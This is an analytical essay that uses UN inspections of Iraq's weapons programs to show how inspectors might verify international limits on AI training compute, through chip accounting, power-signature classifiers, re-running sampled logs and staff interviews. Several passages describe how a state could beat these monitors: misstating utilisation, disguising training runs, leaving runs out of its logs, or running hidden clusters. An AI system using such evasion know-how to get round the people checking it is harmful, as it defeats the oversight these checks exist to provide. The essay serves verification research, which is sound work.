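The Iraq Survey Group settled the question by asking fermentation specialists whether the trailer's main vessel could produce biological weapons agents and whether it could produce hydrogen. In annexes collected with the group's *Bulk BW Agents*, the specialists list 11 features that a fermenter needs, and the vessel had none of them. It did contain a residue that the hydrogen process leaves. The trailer also had spark-resistant lights, a lightning arrestor and a vent above the roof, which are sensible precautions around a flammable gas. Samples showed no trace of weapons agents.

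Al-Kindi's paperwork also matched the trailers. The company had listed a hydrogen production station in its December 2002 declaration to UN inspectors. In one letter it asked for more time because a vessel was late, and one of the two trailers was unfinished. The file also included complaints from the Republican Guard, the intended customer, that the trailer was too bulky and not rugged enough. A forger could have invented these details, but would have had to make them match half-built equipment that investigators could inspect.

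Investigators found evidence against the engineer's story when they visited the sites he had named. He had described a building with vehicle entrances at both ends, but the Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Investigation of Iraq’s Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability* found unbroken sheet metal there, with two-meter walls blocking the way to the supposed doors. At another site, the doorways were too low for trailers of the size he had described. He had also said that a seed-cleaning project was a cover for the mobile units. The project was real and had built ten plants by 1997. Investigators questioned more than 60 people, some of them evasive, and none supported his claim.

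Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet defector, had also told foreign governments which sites to visit, and what the visitors saw there supported his account. The engineer's claims were just as easy to check, but the checks that discredited him came after the invasion.

### Iraq's missing stocks

Iraq kept some of its weapons for about two months after Resolution 687 ordered it to give them up under international supervision. In early July 1991, by Iraq's account, Hussein Kamel ordered subordinates to destroy them in secret. Iraq later said it had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", but destroying them in secret prolonged the process by years. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), inspectors had great trouble working out how much agent, chemical and missile fuel Iraq had destroyed, or when.

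Iraq also used the secret destruction to hide other activities. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles the previous summer, but the true number was 83. It apparently added the other six to conceal missile tests and its efforts to build its own engines, as UNSCOM explained in a United Nations report of October 1995. UNSCOM then had to re-examine everything Iraq had declared about the destruction. Iraq also claimed that it had destroyed all its weapons documents in 1991, but more than half a million pages turned up on the farm near Baghdad in August 1995. From then on, inspectors had good reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding any record it said was lost.

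Two weeks before the invasion of March 2003, UNMOVIC had a list of about 100 unresolved issues, sorted into 29 groups. It said the issues were open because Iraq lacked convincing evidence for its account or, "in a few cases", because evidence conflicted with that account. Most of the issues were therefore claims Iraq had failed to prove, but many governments read the list as an inventory of hidden weapons.

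After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could search the country and question captured officials, but it still could not account for every biological weapon Iraq had declared. Iraq had declared 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. In *Biological Warfare*, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed all the warheads and at least 132 of the bombs. That left up to 25 bombs, about 16% of those declared, whose fragments might still be in the ground. Some of these may never have existed, because the evidence for the original number was uncertain.

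The group found no trace of the hidden biological stockpile that Iraq's accusers had described, and no direct evidence of a new program after 1996. It did find old seed cultures that an official had kept, and secret-service laboratories that Iraq had concealed from the UN.

In 1991 Taha's staff dumped deactivated anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, in an area ringed by the barracks of his special guard. Disclosing this could have explained part of the missing anthrax, but they were afraid to let the regime find out, a motive outsiders would hardly have guessed. They left out the dumping when Iraq confessed to its program in 1995, and did not reveal it until months after the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that this deception had made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account.

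The inspectors had been right that Iraq's figures were false. The Iraq Survey Group thought Iraq had probably made thousands of liters more anthrax than it declared, all before the 1991 war ended. Governments wrongly assumed that the undeclared anthrax still existed. The group thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any.

The missing stocks, the tubes and the mobile laboratories were all part of the public case for invading Iraq. There were other reasons for the war, but it would have been much harder to justify without these claims. Well over 100,000 Iraqis and more than 4,000 American soldiers died in the war and the violence that followed.

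### What an unexplained remainder can show

The material balance that helped expose al-Hakam in 1995 was calculated in the same way as the one that misled governments in 2003. The two cases differed in whether an innocent explanation could account for the gap and in how much other evidence there was.

| | Growth medium, 1995 | Weapons and agents, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What Iraq could not account for | About 17 tonnes of medium | Items it said it had destroyed in 1991 |
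| Could the innocent explanation cover the amount? | No, since hospitals used far too little | Yes, since secret destruction could cover almost any amount |
| Other evidence of forbidden use | Unsuitable products, "recreated" papers, an attempt to order virulent strains | Mainly the tubes and the mobile laboratories, which did not hold up |
| What investigators later established | Iraq had made weapons agents at al-Hakam | Iraq had probably made more anthrax than it declared, but investigators found no stockpile |

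Suppose that a state hiding weapons would leave a gap in its accounts 95% of the time, and that a state that had destroyed them secretly without keeping records would leave one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so a gap barely helps inspectors distinguish between the two. If a state that destroyed its weapons under supervision would leave a gap only 20% of the time, a gap is strong evidence against supervised destruction, but Iraq had already admitted that it destroyed its weapons in secret.

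An unexplained remainder therefore shows that records are missing or false. To show forbidden use, inspectors need further evidence that would be unlikely if the innocent explanation were true, and that evidence has to survive checking. The single leaf and stem sample behind Haig's speech and the engineer's account of mobile laboratories both seemed to be such evidence, but neither survived checking.

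### The strike on al-Shifa

In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, thirteen days after bombs killed more than 200 people at two US embassies in East Africa. US officials said that soil from near the plant contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, and they linked the plant to Osama bin Laden. Sudan said the factory made medicines.

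The al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which the United States bombed in 1998, certainly made medicines, but that didn't rule out weapons work, since al-Hakam had also made real products. Soil from the site could have been much stronger evidence, but Washington relied on a sample collected in secret, and no independent laboratory confirmed the result. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, which the United States opposed. The accusation that the factory was linked to chemical weapons remains unproven, and the strike deprived a poor country of one of its main producers of medicines.

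Waiting for better evidence has risks too. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992), a commentary on investigating alleged attacks, points out that a strict standard of proof lets some violators escape, while a looser one condemns some innocent countries. But Washington could have had a second laboratory test the soil without lowering its standard for guilt.

### How a proven lie affects a later truth

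Iraq told the UN in 2002 that it had carried out no forbidden work since inspectors left in 1998. Its history made such a denial almost worthless as evidence. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a state has weapons, and they expect an armed state to admit it half the time. A denial then lowers the probability to 33%. If they have learned that the state will deny having weapons whether or not it has them, a denial leaves the probability at 50%.

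Inspectors had learned from experience to expect Iraq to withhold information. In 1995 UNSCOM noted that Iraq mostly provided new information about its missiles only when UNSCOM clearly had it from another source. A government that does this for years cannot easily show that it has finally disclosed everything.

A state's motives can change. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq gave up its biological weapons program in late 1995 because being caught with it would have threatened the sanctions relief that the country badly needed. In 2000 an Iraqi research center began building a small single-cell protein plant at al-Hamath, with equipment left over from a failed attempt to make citric acid. According to a local resident, the military removed all the equipment before UN inspectors arrived. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that the protein work was a cover story, though anyone who remembered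 al-Hakam would have suspected one, because al-Hakam had claimed to make the same product.

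## Checking an AI compute explanation by accounting for the chips' work

Iraq's explanation of al-Hakam failed largely because UNSCOM could compare the growth medium Iraq had bought with the amount its hospitals could use. Inspectors could attempt a similar comparison with AI chips, which can do only a limited amount of arithmetic in a given time. If states agreed to limit large training runs, as several groups of researchers have proposed, a government with many chips might have to explain how it had used them.

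### What governments have agreed

No agreement between governments requires such an explanation yet. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The official Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI and mentions neither limits on training nor declarations about chips. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was also unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

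The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Counting a chip's operations measures how much computing was done, so it would not help to check a promise about who makes a decision.

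A limit on training seems some way off. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Researchers have gone further than governments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four would ban training runs above a fixed size, but their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other scholars, explores how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments.

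### A material balance for compute

The calculation begins with the number of chips and their peak speed. Multiplying these by the time the chips were running and by their utilisation gives the work they did, which should match the work the state has declared:

chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation = declared work

Running time excludes the hours when chips were idle. A state with more chips than its declared work needed can therefore say that some were idle or that all ran inefficiently.

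*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this kind of check compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Some chip-hours can remain unexplained, just as UNSCOM did not need to know to the nearest kilogram how much growth medium Iraqi hospitals used.

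### A chatbot with chips to spare

Suppose inspectors ask a state what 20,000 chips did over 90 days. The state says they ran a chatbot that processed 10¹⁴ tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. For each token, the model uses 10¹¹ of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each parameter takes about two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
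|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity | 20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Declared work | 10¹⁴ tokens × 10¹¹ parameters × 2 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilisation at which the account balances | Declared work ÷ peak capacity | 13% |
| Chip time needed if the chatbot could run at 30% | 13 ÷ 30 | 43%, or about 39 days |
| Chip time left over | The other 57% | About 51 days |
| Training possible in that time at 40% utilisation | 57% of peak capacity × 40% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

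An honest operator could well run at 13% utilisation. A company may keep chips idle so that its customers get quick answers, and it needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day. Training can usually keep chips busier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that training runs commonly reach around 50%, so the 40% in the table is cautious.

The spare time would allow a hidden training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Crossing the threshold puts extra duties on the developer but does not ban the model. The run would also be 36 times the strictest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, but less than 4% of the loosest.

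If there was such a run, the state has told the truth about its chips, its model and its customers. Its only false figure is the utilisation, which no customer could contradict. The state knows how many chips it has to account for, so it can pick whatever utilisation makes the account balance. UNSCOM suspected Iraq of adjusting its figures for growth medium in the same way. An account that balances at 13% is therefore almost no evidence that the chips did only what the state says.

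What matters is how efficiently the chatbot could have run. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Highest utilisation the chatbot could reach | Training possible in the spare time |
|---|---|
| 13% | None |
| 15% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to be confident that the chatbot could not exceed about 15%. To rule out 10²⁴, they would need to know the figure to within about a fifth of a percentage point, which is unrealistic. If the limit were 10²⁷, they would hardly need an explanation from this state, because its 20,000 chips would take about four years to reach that limit even if they did nothing but train.

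Iraq's hospital story required an error of at least 14-fold, but here a 2.3-fold error in the utilisation figure is enough to hide a run well above the European threshold.

A limit on speed would avoid much of this difficulty, because inspectors could enforce it largely by counting chips and checking how they are connected. One of the eight proposals would also ban computing at more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, half the combined peak speed of these chips. But that ban would forbid a large, genuine chatbot service too.

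### Where the figures would come from

The number of chips should be the most reliable figure. Inspectors could visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. They also describe a way to estimate a chip's location without a visit, by timing its responses to servers around the world. This would probably require more secure chips, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

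Inspectors can check the owner's count of chips against sales records, as they did with suppliers' records for Iraq's growth medium. These records are less reliable when the seller and the buyer answer to the same government. Bessent says China is buying few of the American chips it is allowed to have and is trying to develop its own. To a foreign inspector, a Chinese chip maker's invoices to a Chinese data center might be little more reliable than papers from TSMID, the import office that served as civilian cover for Iraq's weapons program.

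Baker and colleagues raise a similar worry about peak speed, which a manufacturer could misstate to help its customer. Inspectors could compare the chip with a known one, or take a sample apart and scan its circuits. They would also have to decide which kind of arithmetic to count, because many AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

Running time is fairly easy to measure. Companies already charge customers by the chip-hour, and an electricity meter on each server's power supply would show when the server was working. Inspectors would need seals and cameras to detect tampering, and would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors read the instruments on site while the owner watches. The owner could take apart a random sample of the meters to check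 for spying equipment.

Power readings are a much rougher guide to how much arithmetic a running chip did. In principle, inspectors could estimate the arithmetic by multiplying the energy the chip used by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. But that ratio changes with the type of arithmetic, how much data moves in and out of memory, and the chip's clock speed, temperature and wear. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The differences between types of work are larger, so the same reading might fit a certain amount of training or a different amount of inference.

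Inspectors could instead estimate the best achievable utilisation, either from published results for similar systems or by running the same model on trusted chips of the same type. If they set the estimate low, a cheating state can hide work in the gap between the estimate and the utilisation it actually achieves, but if they set it high, they will accuse honest operators. For example, an operator that really ran the chatbot at 13% when inspectors thought 30% was possible would have about 25 million chip-hours it could not explain.

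Baker and colleagues propose helping such an operator reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save on electricity. They acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology to a rival. The US government tightened China's access to advanced chips in the same week that the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, so it would probably be reluctant to teach Chinese engineers to get more out of the chips they have.

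A cruder solution is to switch off the surplus chips. In the example, the state could shut down about 11,000 of its 20,000 chips if the chatbot could run at 30%, and meters could confirm that they stayed off. A state that refused would have to show why it needed them. It might have a good reason, such as a rush of users every evening, which inspectors could check against the chatbot's traffic over the day.

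### Evidence for the declared work

The declared work in the example depends on the number of tokens handled and the model's active parameter count, both of which would come from the operator's logs. Inspectors could calculate the number of operations from the model's design or measure it by re-running small parts of the work, but they would first need to know that the logs were genuine.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier secure evidence at the time by recording a hash and a timestamp for all data entering and leaving a data center. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it is practically impossible to find different data that gives the same code. If a dispute arose later, the operator would have to produce declared work that matched the stored hashes. The verifier would not need to read any private conversations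 until then.

An operator whose traffic had been hashed could not "recreate" its records, as Iraq did with its delivery papers, without causing a detectable mismatch with the hashes. The operator could still send the chatbot pointless questions to make it look busier, so a matching log would be evidence that the traffic was real but not that anyone had wanted the answers.

Some of the declared work may not involve AI models, because AI chips can also run scientific simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move this work to other kinds of chips, or let inspectors classify it from its code or its patterns of data movement. If the work is not sensitive, the operator could show it to the inspectors. A government's claim that its chips had spent two months on secret military simulations would be harder to verify, because the government would have a legitimate reason to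 refuse all of these checks.

### What remains after the work is finished

AI training leaves less lasting evidence than biological weapons production. UNSCOM could still find drums of growth medium years after Iraq bought them, and biological traces survived at both al-Hakam and Sverdlovsk. A chip holds no trace of a training run once its memory is cleared. Only the logs and the model's files remain, and the owner can delete them or move them to another building.

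*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses nuclear safeguards as a model for AI and stresses the limits of the comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks declared nuclear material through each facility and supports its accounts with surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. An inspector who doubts a nuclear plant's accounts can send a cloth wiped along a bench to a laboratory, but nobody can take a similar sample from a data center.

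The timing of an agreement therefore matters a great deal, because inspectors could check computing far better if meters and hashes were in place before it happened. UNSCOM could test Iraq's account of its past with suppliers' records and leftover drums, but inspectors who demanded a history of computing would have only invoices, electricity bills and whatever logs the state chose to hand over.

Efficiency also changes faster in computing than in a hospital laboratory. Engineers can cut the compute a chatbot needs within months, so an estimate of its best utilisation soon goes out of date. They also find ways to train models with less compute, so a limit on training compute would have to fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous abilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. A lower limit requires a more precise balance. As the example shows, a utilisation estimate good enough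 to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may be useless for ruling out one of 10²⁴.

### What makes chips easier to follow

Unlike fermenters, which many companies make, advanced AI chips come from very few. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to specialized memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored data center is technically feasible, and that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today.

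Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as the chips in the example, draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the 20,000 chips in the example would use roughly 43 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Someone has to supply and bill for that power, and the resulting records, like the wind readings at Sverdlovsk, exist whether or not anyone plans to inspect them. However, many governments control their own power companies.

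Data centers automatically keep detailed logs because engineers need them to find faults and accountants need them to bill customers. If a state had no logs for a 20,000-chip cluster, that would be much more suspicious than Iraq's missing hospital records. But most of the methods for using such records are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the great majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that, without substantial progress, states could probably still evade technical monitoring on or around the chips.

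### Chips outside the account

Accounting for all the chips' work at a declared data center does not show whether the state has an undeclared one. Al-Hakam went unnoticed until Iraq declared it. A hidden cluster the size of the one in the example could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in the same 90 days, which is more than the state could hide by training on the declared chips when the chatbot leaves them idle.

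Public information shows who owns most advanced AI chips, but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. The sites it had identified held only 15% of the chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and an intelligence agency would surely find more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. That guess sets an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

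How easily a satellite can find a data center depends on its cooling equipment:

- A site with 10,000 H100-type chips fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower of any kind.
- A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
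- A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for a boundary near 10 MW comes from one software classifier, which found every data center above that size in its test images. It missed all four smaller ones, but four is too few to establish where satellite searches begin to fail. A cooling tower is also only a first clue that a building is a data center. In a country with 100,000 buildings of modest size, if 3% had cooling towers, there would be 3,000 buildings to look at, though fewer would have the tall, ground-mounted towers typical of a data center.

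Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a steady load of 10 MW could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a university campus. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Combining satellite images with power records would narrow the list considerably, unless the owner had disguised both.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively concealing them, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which calls undeclared facilities "dark compute", examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal clusters on the seabed. It notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build such clusters at the scale that frontier training requires.

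Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Several modest data centers can increasingly work together on one training run, so even a good search for a single huge site might find nothing. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each country would still need a way to check the other's tracking, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

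Rented chips complicate the account further, because a government can use a data center in another country, where the work would appear in someone else's account. Cloud companies could report their customers, as banks report suspicious payments, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that this would miss chips an organization keeps on its own premises.

If inspectors found an undeclared data center, they would still have to ask what it was for. Like Iraq's buyer of aluminum tubes, a country under export controls has a reason to lie about smuggled chips even if they only run an ordinary chatbot.

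## Checking an AI compute explanation by re-running work and questioning staff

Once inspectors know how much computing a data center could have done, they need to find out what kind of work it did. They could judge this from the chips' electricity use and network traffic, repeat some of the logged work, or ask the staff.

### Recognizing training from outside

Training and inference load a chip differently. In training, a model makes a prediction, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters. Inference involves only the prediction. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that calculating those contributions takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference.

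One team built a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, using nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around a single chip's power cables and found that training stood out most when the model was adjusting its parameters. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole data center and looked for the rhythm of a large training run, in which, about once a second, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results.

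| Study | Main result | Training detected under the most effective disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of all samples classified correctly, on nine types of chip | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work, on one chip | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised training detected with 1% false alarms, in simulation | As little as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

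Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms if forbidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, so it is about 32 times as likely to flag training as other work. If one chip in a hundred were secretly training, a flagged chip would have only about a 25% chance of being one of them. A large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, which would be much stronger evidence, but an honest operator running an unusual job on thousands of chips might also set off that many.

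A classifier is weakest against an operator who wants to mislead it, because the operator decides how the job runs and can make it look like something else. A state could also practice in private on a copy of the monitoring system until its disguise worked. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used pass through software that the operator controls, so their results hold only if new security features stop the operator from forging the numbers. An outside probe avoids that problem, but inspectors would need access to the hardware to install the probe and guard it.

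Disguising a training run makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. The most effective disguise in the simulated data center caused no slowdown, but in small experiments it made the model learn so poorly that reaching the same result took roughly two to four times as much compute. A state that needs that much extra compute can hide only a much smaller run.

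*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require inspectors to predict how an operator will disguise its work. Inspectors first record a chip's supply current during the declared work, then look for departures from that recording. On one chip running a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained hidden training. In a test that hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference, it caught all of them, usually within a few seconds.

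An alarm of this kind shows that the work was undeclared, but the work may still have been permitted. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent cause. The monitor can also miss hidden training. If training contaminated the original recording, the monitor may treat hidden training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to run known training on the chip from time to time to check that the alarm still works, and Kimpson found that some faulty monitors would pass an easy version of that check.

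Network traffic offers more evidence, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. Reading everything that passes between the chips would be the most thorough way to monitor traffic, but Baker and colleagues note that this would mean redesigning some of the hardware around them. Cloud companies' billing records already provide cruder evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer who rents many chips joined by a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

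Reinforcement learning makes all of this harder. In this type of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, and is then adjusted to make the attempts that scored well more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up most of the computing. A power meter would record long stretches that looked like a chatbot at work, interrupted by short bursts of training. If the two parts ran on separate chips, the chips producing the attempts would run only inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

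The chips would behave much the same in a chatbot service, but the chatbot's answers would go to customers, while the attempts would go back into training. Inspectors could therefore learn more from records of what left the building than from the power readings. Even those records would not be conclusive, because a company can save its chatbot's real conversations and train on them a year later, making the original inference part of a training run.

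### Repeating a sample of the work

Re-running tests the operator's log directly. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that works in four steps:

1. While the chips are working, devices on the network cables give the inspectors hashes of all the data going in and out, which commits the operator to its records.
2. Later, the inspectors pick entries from the operator's log at random.
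3. The operator loads the data, model and code for those entries into an isolated group of machines, which repeats the work.
4. The machines compare the new result with the logged one and report only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the two match.

For a chatbot, the inspectors would regenerate the answers to a sample of requests. For a training run, they would start from one saved version of the model and check that the logged training steps produce the next saved version.

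Inspectors can re-run a tiny part of the logged work and have a good chance of catching a lie. If a fraction f of the log is false and they check n entries, the probability of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of the log is false, inspectors who check 300 entries will find a false one about 95% of the time.

| Share of the log that is false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a false entry |
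|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Checking 300 random entries works about as well on a log of a billion entries as on a log of a million. But each entry has to represent the same amount of computing. Otherwise an operator could hide a whole training run in one false entry among millions of true ones, and the random checks would almost certainly miss it.

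Inspectors may be able to deter cheating without being close to certain of detecting it. Cankaya argues that a state trying to cheat in secret will be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If 1% of the log is false, even 30 checks give a 26% chance of detection. That would be enough if the loss were about four times the expected gain.

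### What re-running can miss

The formula covers only work that is in the log. A state that kept a secret training run out of its log could pass every check, because every entry in the sample would be true. Re-running therefore has to be combined with an account of the chips' total work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on an older Nvidia chip to calculate how the two methods support each other. Power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than everything the chip could have done at its declared settings. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the most work that could be hidden fell to about 6% of that capacity.

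Re-running work may also fail to reproduce an accurate log exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on what else a chip is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same request 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness removed, produced 80 different answers.

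Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by comparing the answers token by token. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. When the operator and the inspectors used the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. The remaining differences were small enough that the method could detect a cheaper, compressed version of a model from about 300 tokens of output.

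Repeating a training run is harder because small differences can build up. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that two models trained on different types of chip can end up with different parameters, even with the same seed and the same data in the same order. Inspectors would need the same type of chip, or a rule for how much difference to accept.

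A looser rule for what counts as a match makes false entries harder to catch. If 1% of entries were false and the comparison detected only half of the false ones it covered, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching at least one, down from 95%. True entries can also fail to match. If one in a thousand did, an honest operator would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A single mismatch should therefore lead to more checks rather than an accusation.

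Re-running a job could also expose secrets, because the machines that repeat it need the operator's code and data, and often the model itself. Scher and Thiergart call this a major drawback and compare the sensitivity of such information, in some futures, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. In Cankaya's design, the data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Several machines from different makers would repeat the security-critical calculations and check each other, so neither government would have to trust the other's chips. The design is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to look for flaws.

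Also, a match shows only that the logged calculation gives the logged result. The operator might have listed the same work twice or padded a program with steps it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the log for near-duplicates and the code for unused steps, and expect the padding to be harder to find.

### Testing the declared product

UNSCOM tested whether al-Hakam's biopesticide could kill insects. The equivalent for AI is to ask whether the declared product exists, whether anyone uses it, and whether it needed all the compute attributed to it.

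A state should be able to show easily that its product exists. If it says it trained a model for two months to forecast the weather, inspectors can give the model last year's measurements and compare its forecasts with what happened. They can also compare the model's quality with the declared compute, because performance tends to improve predictably with the compute used in training. If the model is much better than the declared compute should allow, that suggests the state left some training out of its account. A much worse model is ambiguous, as the biopesticide samples were, because the compute may have gone elsewhere or the engineers may just have been bad at their jobs.

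Users are better evidence if someone outside the state's control can confirm that they exist. Foreign banks have records of foreign customers' payments, and app stores count downloads. A service used only by the state's ministries would have no such outside records. Al-Hakam sold most of its pesticide to the commission that owned the plant, so its sales figures were weak evidence of demand.

Asking how much compute the product needed is the most useful of these tests. The chatbot in the earlier example supposedly handled 10¹⁴ tokens in 90 days. If it had ten million users, that would be about 110,000 tokens per user per day, roughly the length of a novel. People chatting would not come close to that, but programmers using automated assistants might, because such software can read and write a great deal unattended. The state could then name the firms that employ these programmers, and the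 inspectors could ask the firms. If the chatbot had a billion users, each would use about 1,100 tokens a day, which is unremarkable.

Baker and colleagues call this kind of test a sanity check. Their example is a large AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. The claim would be suspicious even if every simulation were real, because such a company has little reason to run them.

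Al-Hakam shows why a real product is not enough to confirm a civilian explanation. An inspector could have held the plant's feed powder and met the people who tested it, but hardly any of the feed was yeast grown in the fermenters, the equipment that needed explaining. A state could likewise run a popular chatbot on a tenth of its chips and point to it when asked about the rest. Inspectors should also check when the product began, because most of al-Hakam's product appeared only after the first inspection.

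### What the staff could reveal

Large AI projects employ many people who might notice a false account. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors to Google's Gemini and 287 to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centers. Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new hardware, so governments could start them sooner than most technical checks.

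The main difficulty is giving employees a safe way to talk. A government that reads its citizens' messages could block a report or punish its author. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a building near the workplace that the inspectors secure themselves. The operator would have to send a range of employees there regularly, so a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Each visitor could privately read the parts of the state's declaration about their work and say whether they were accurate. The two sides would agree on the questions in advance, which would help keep employees from giving away trade secrets.

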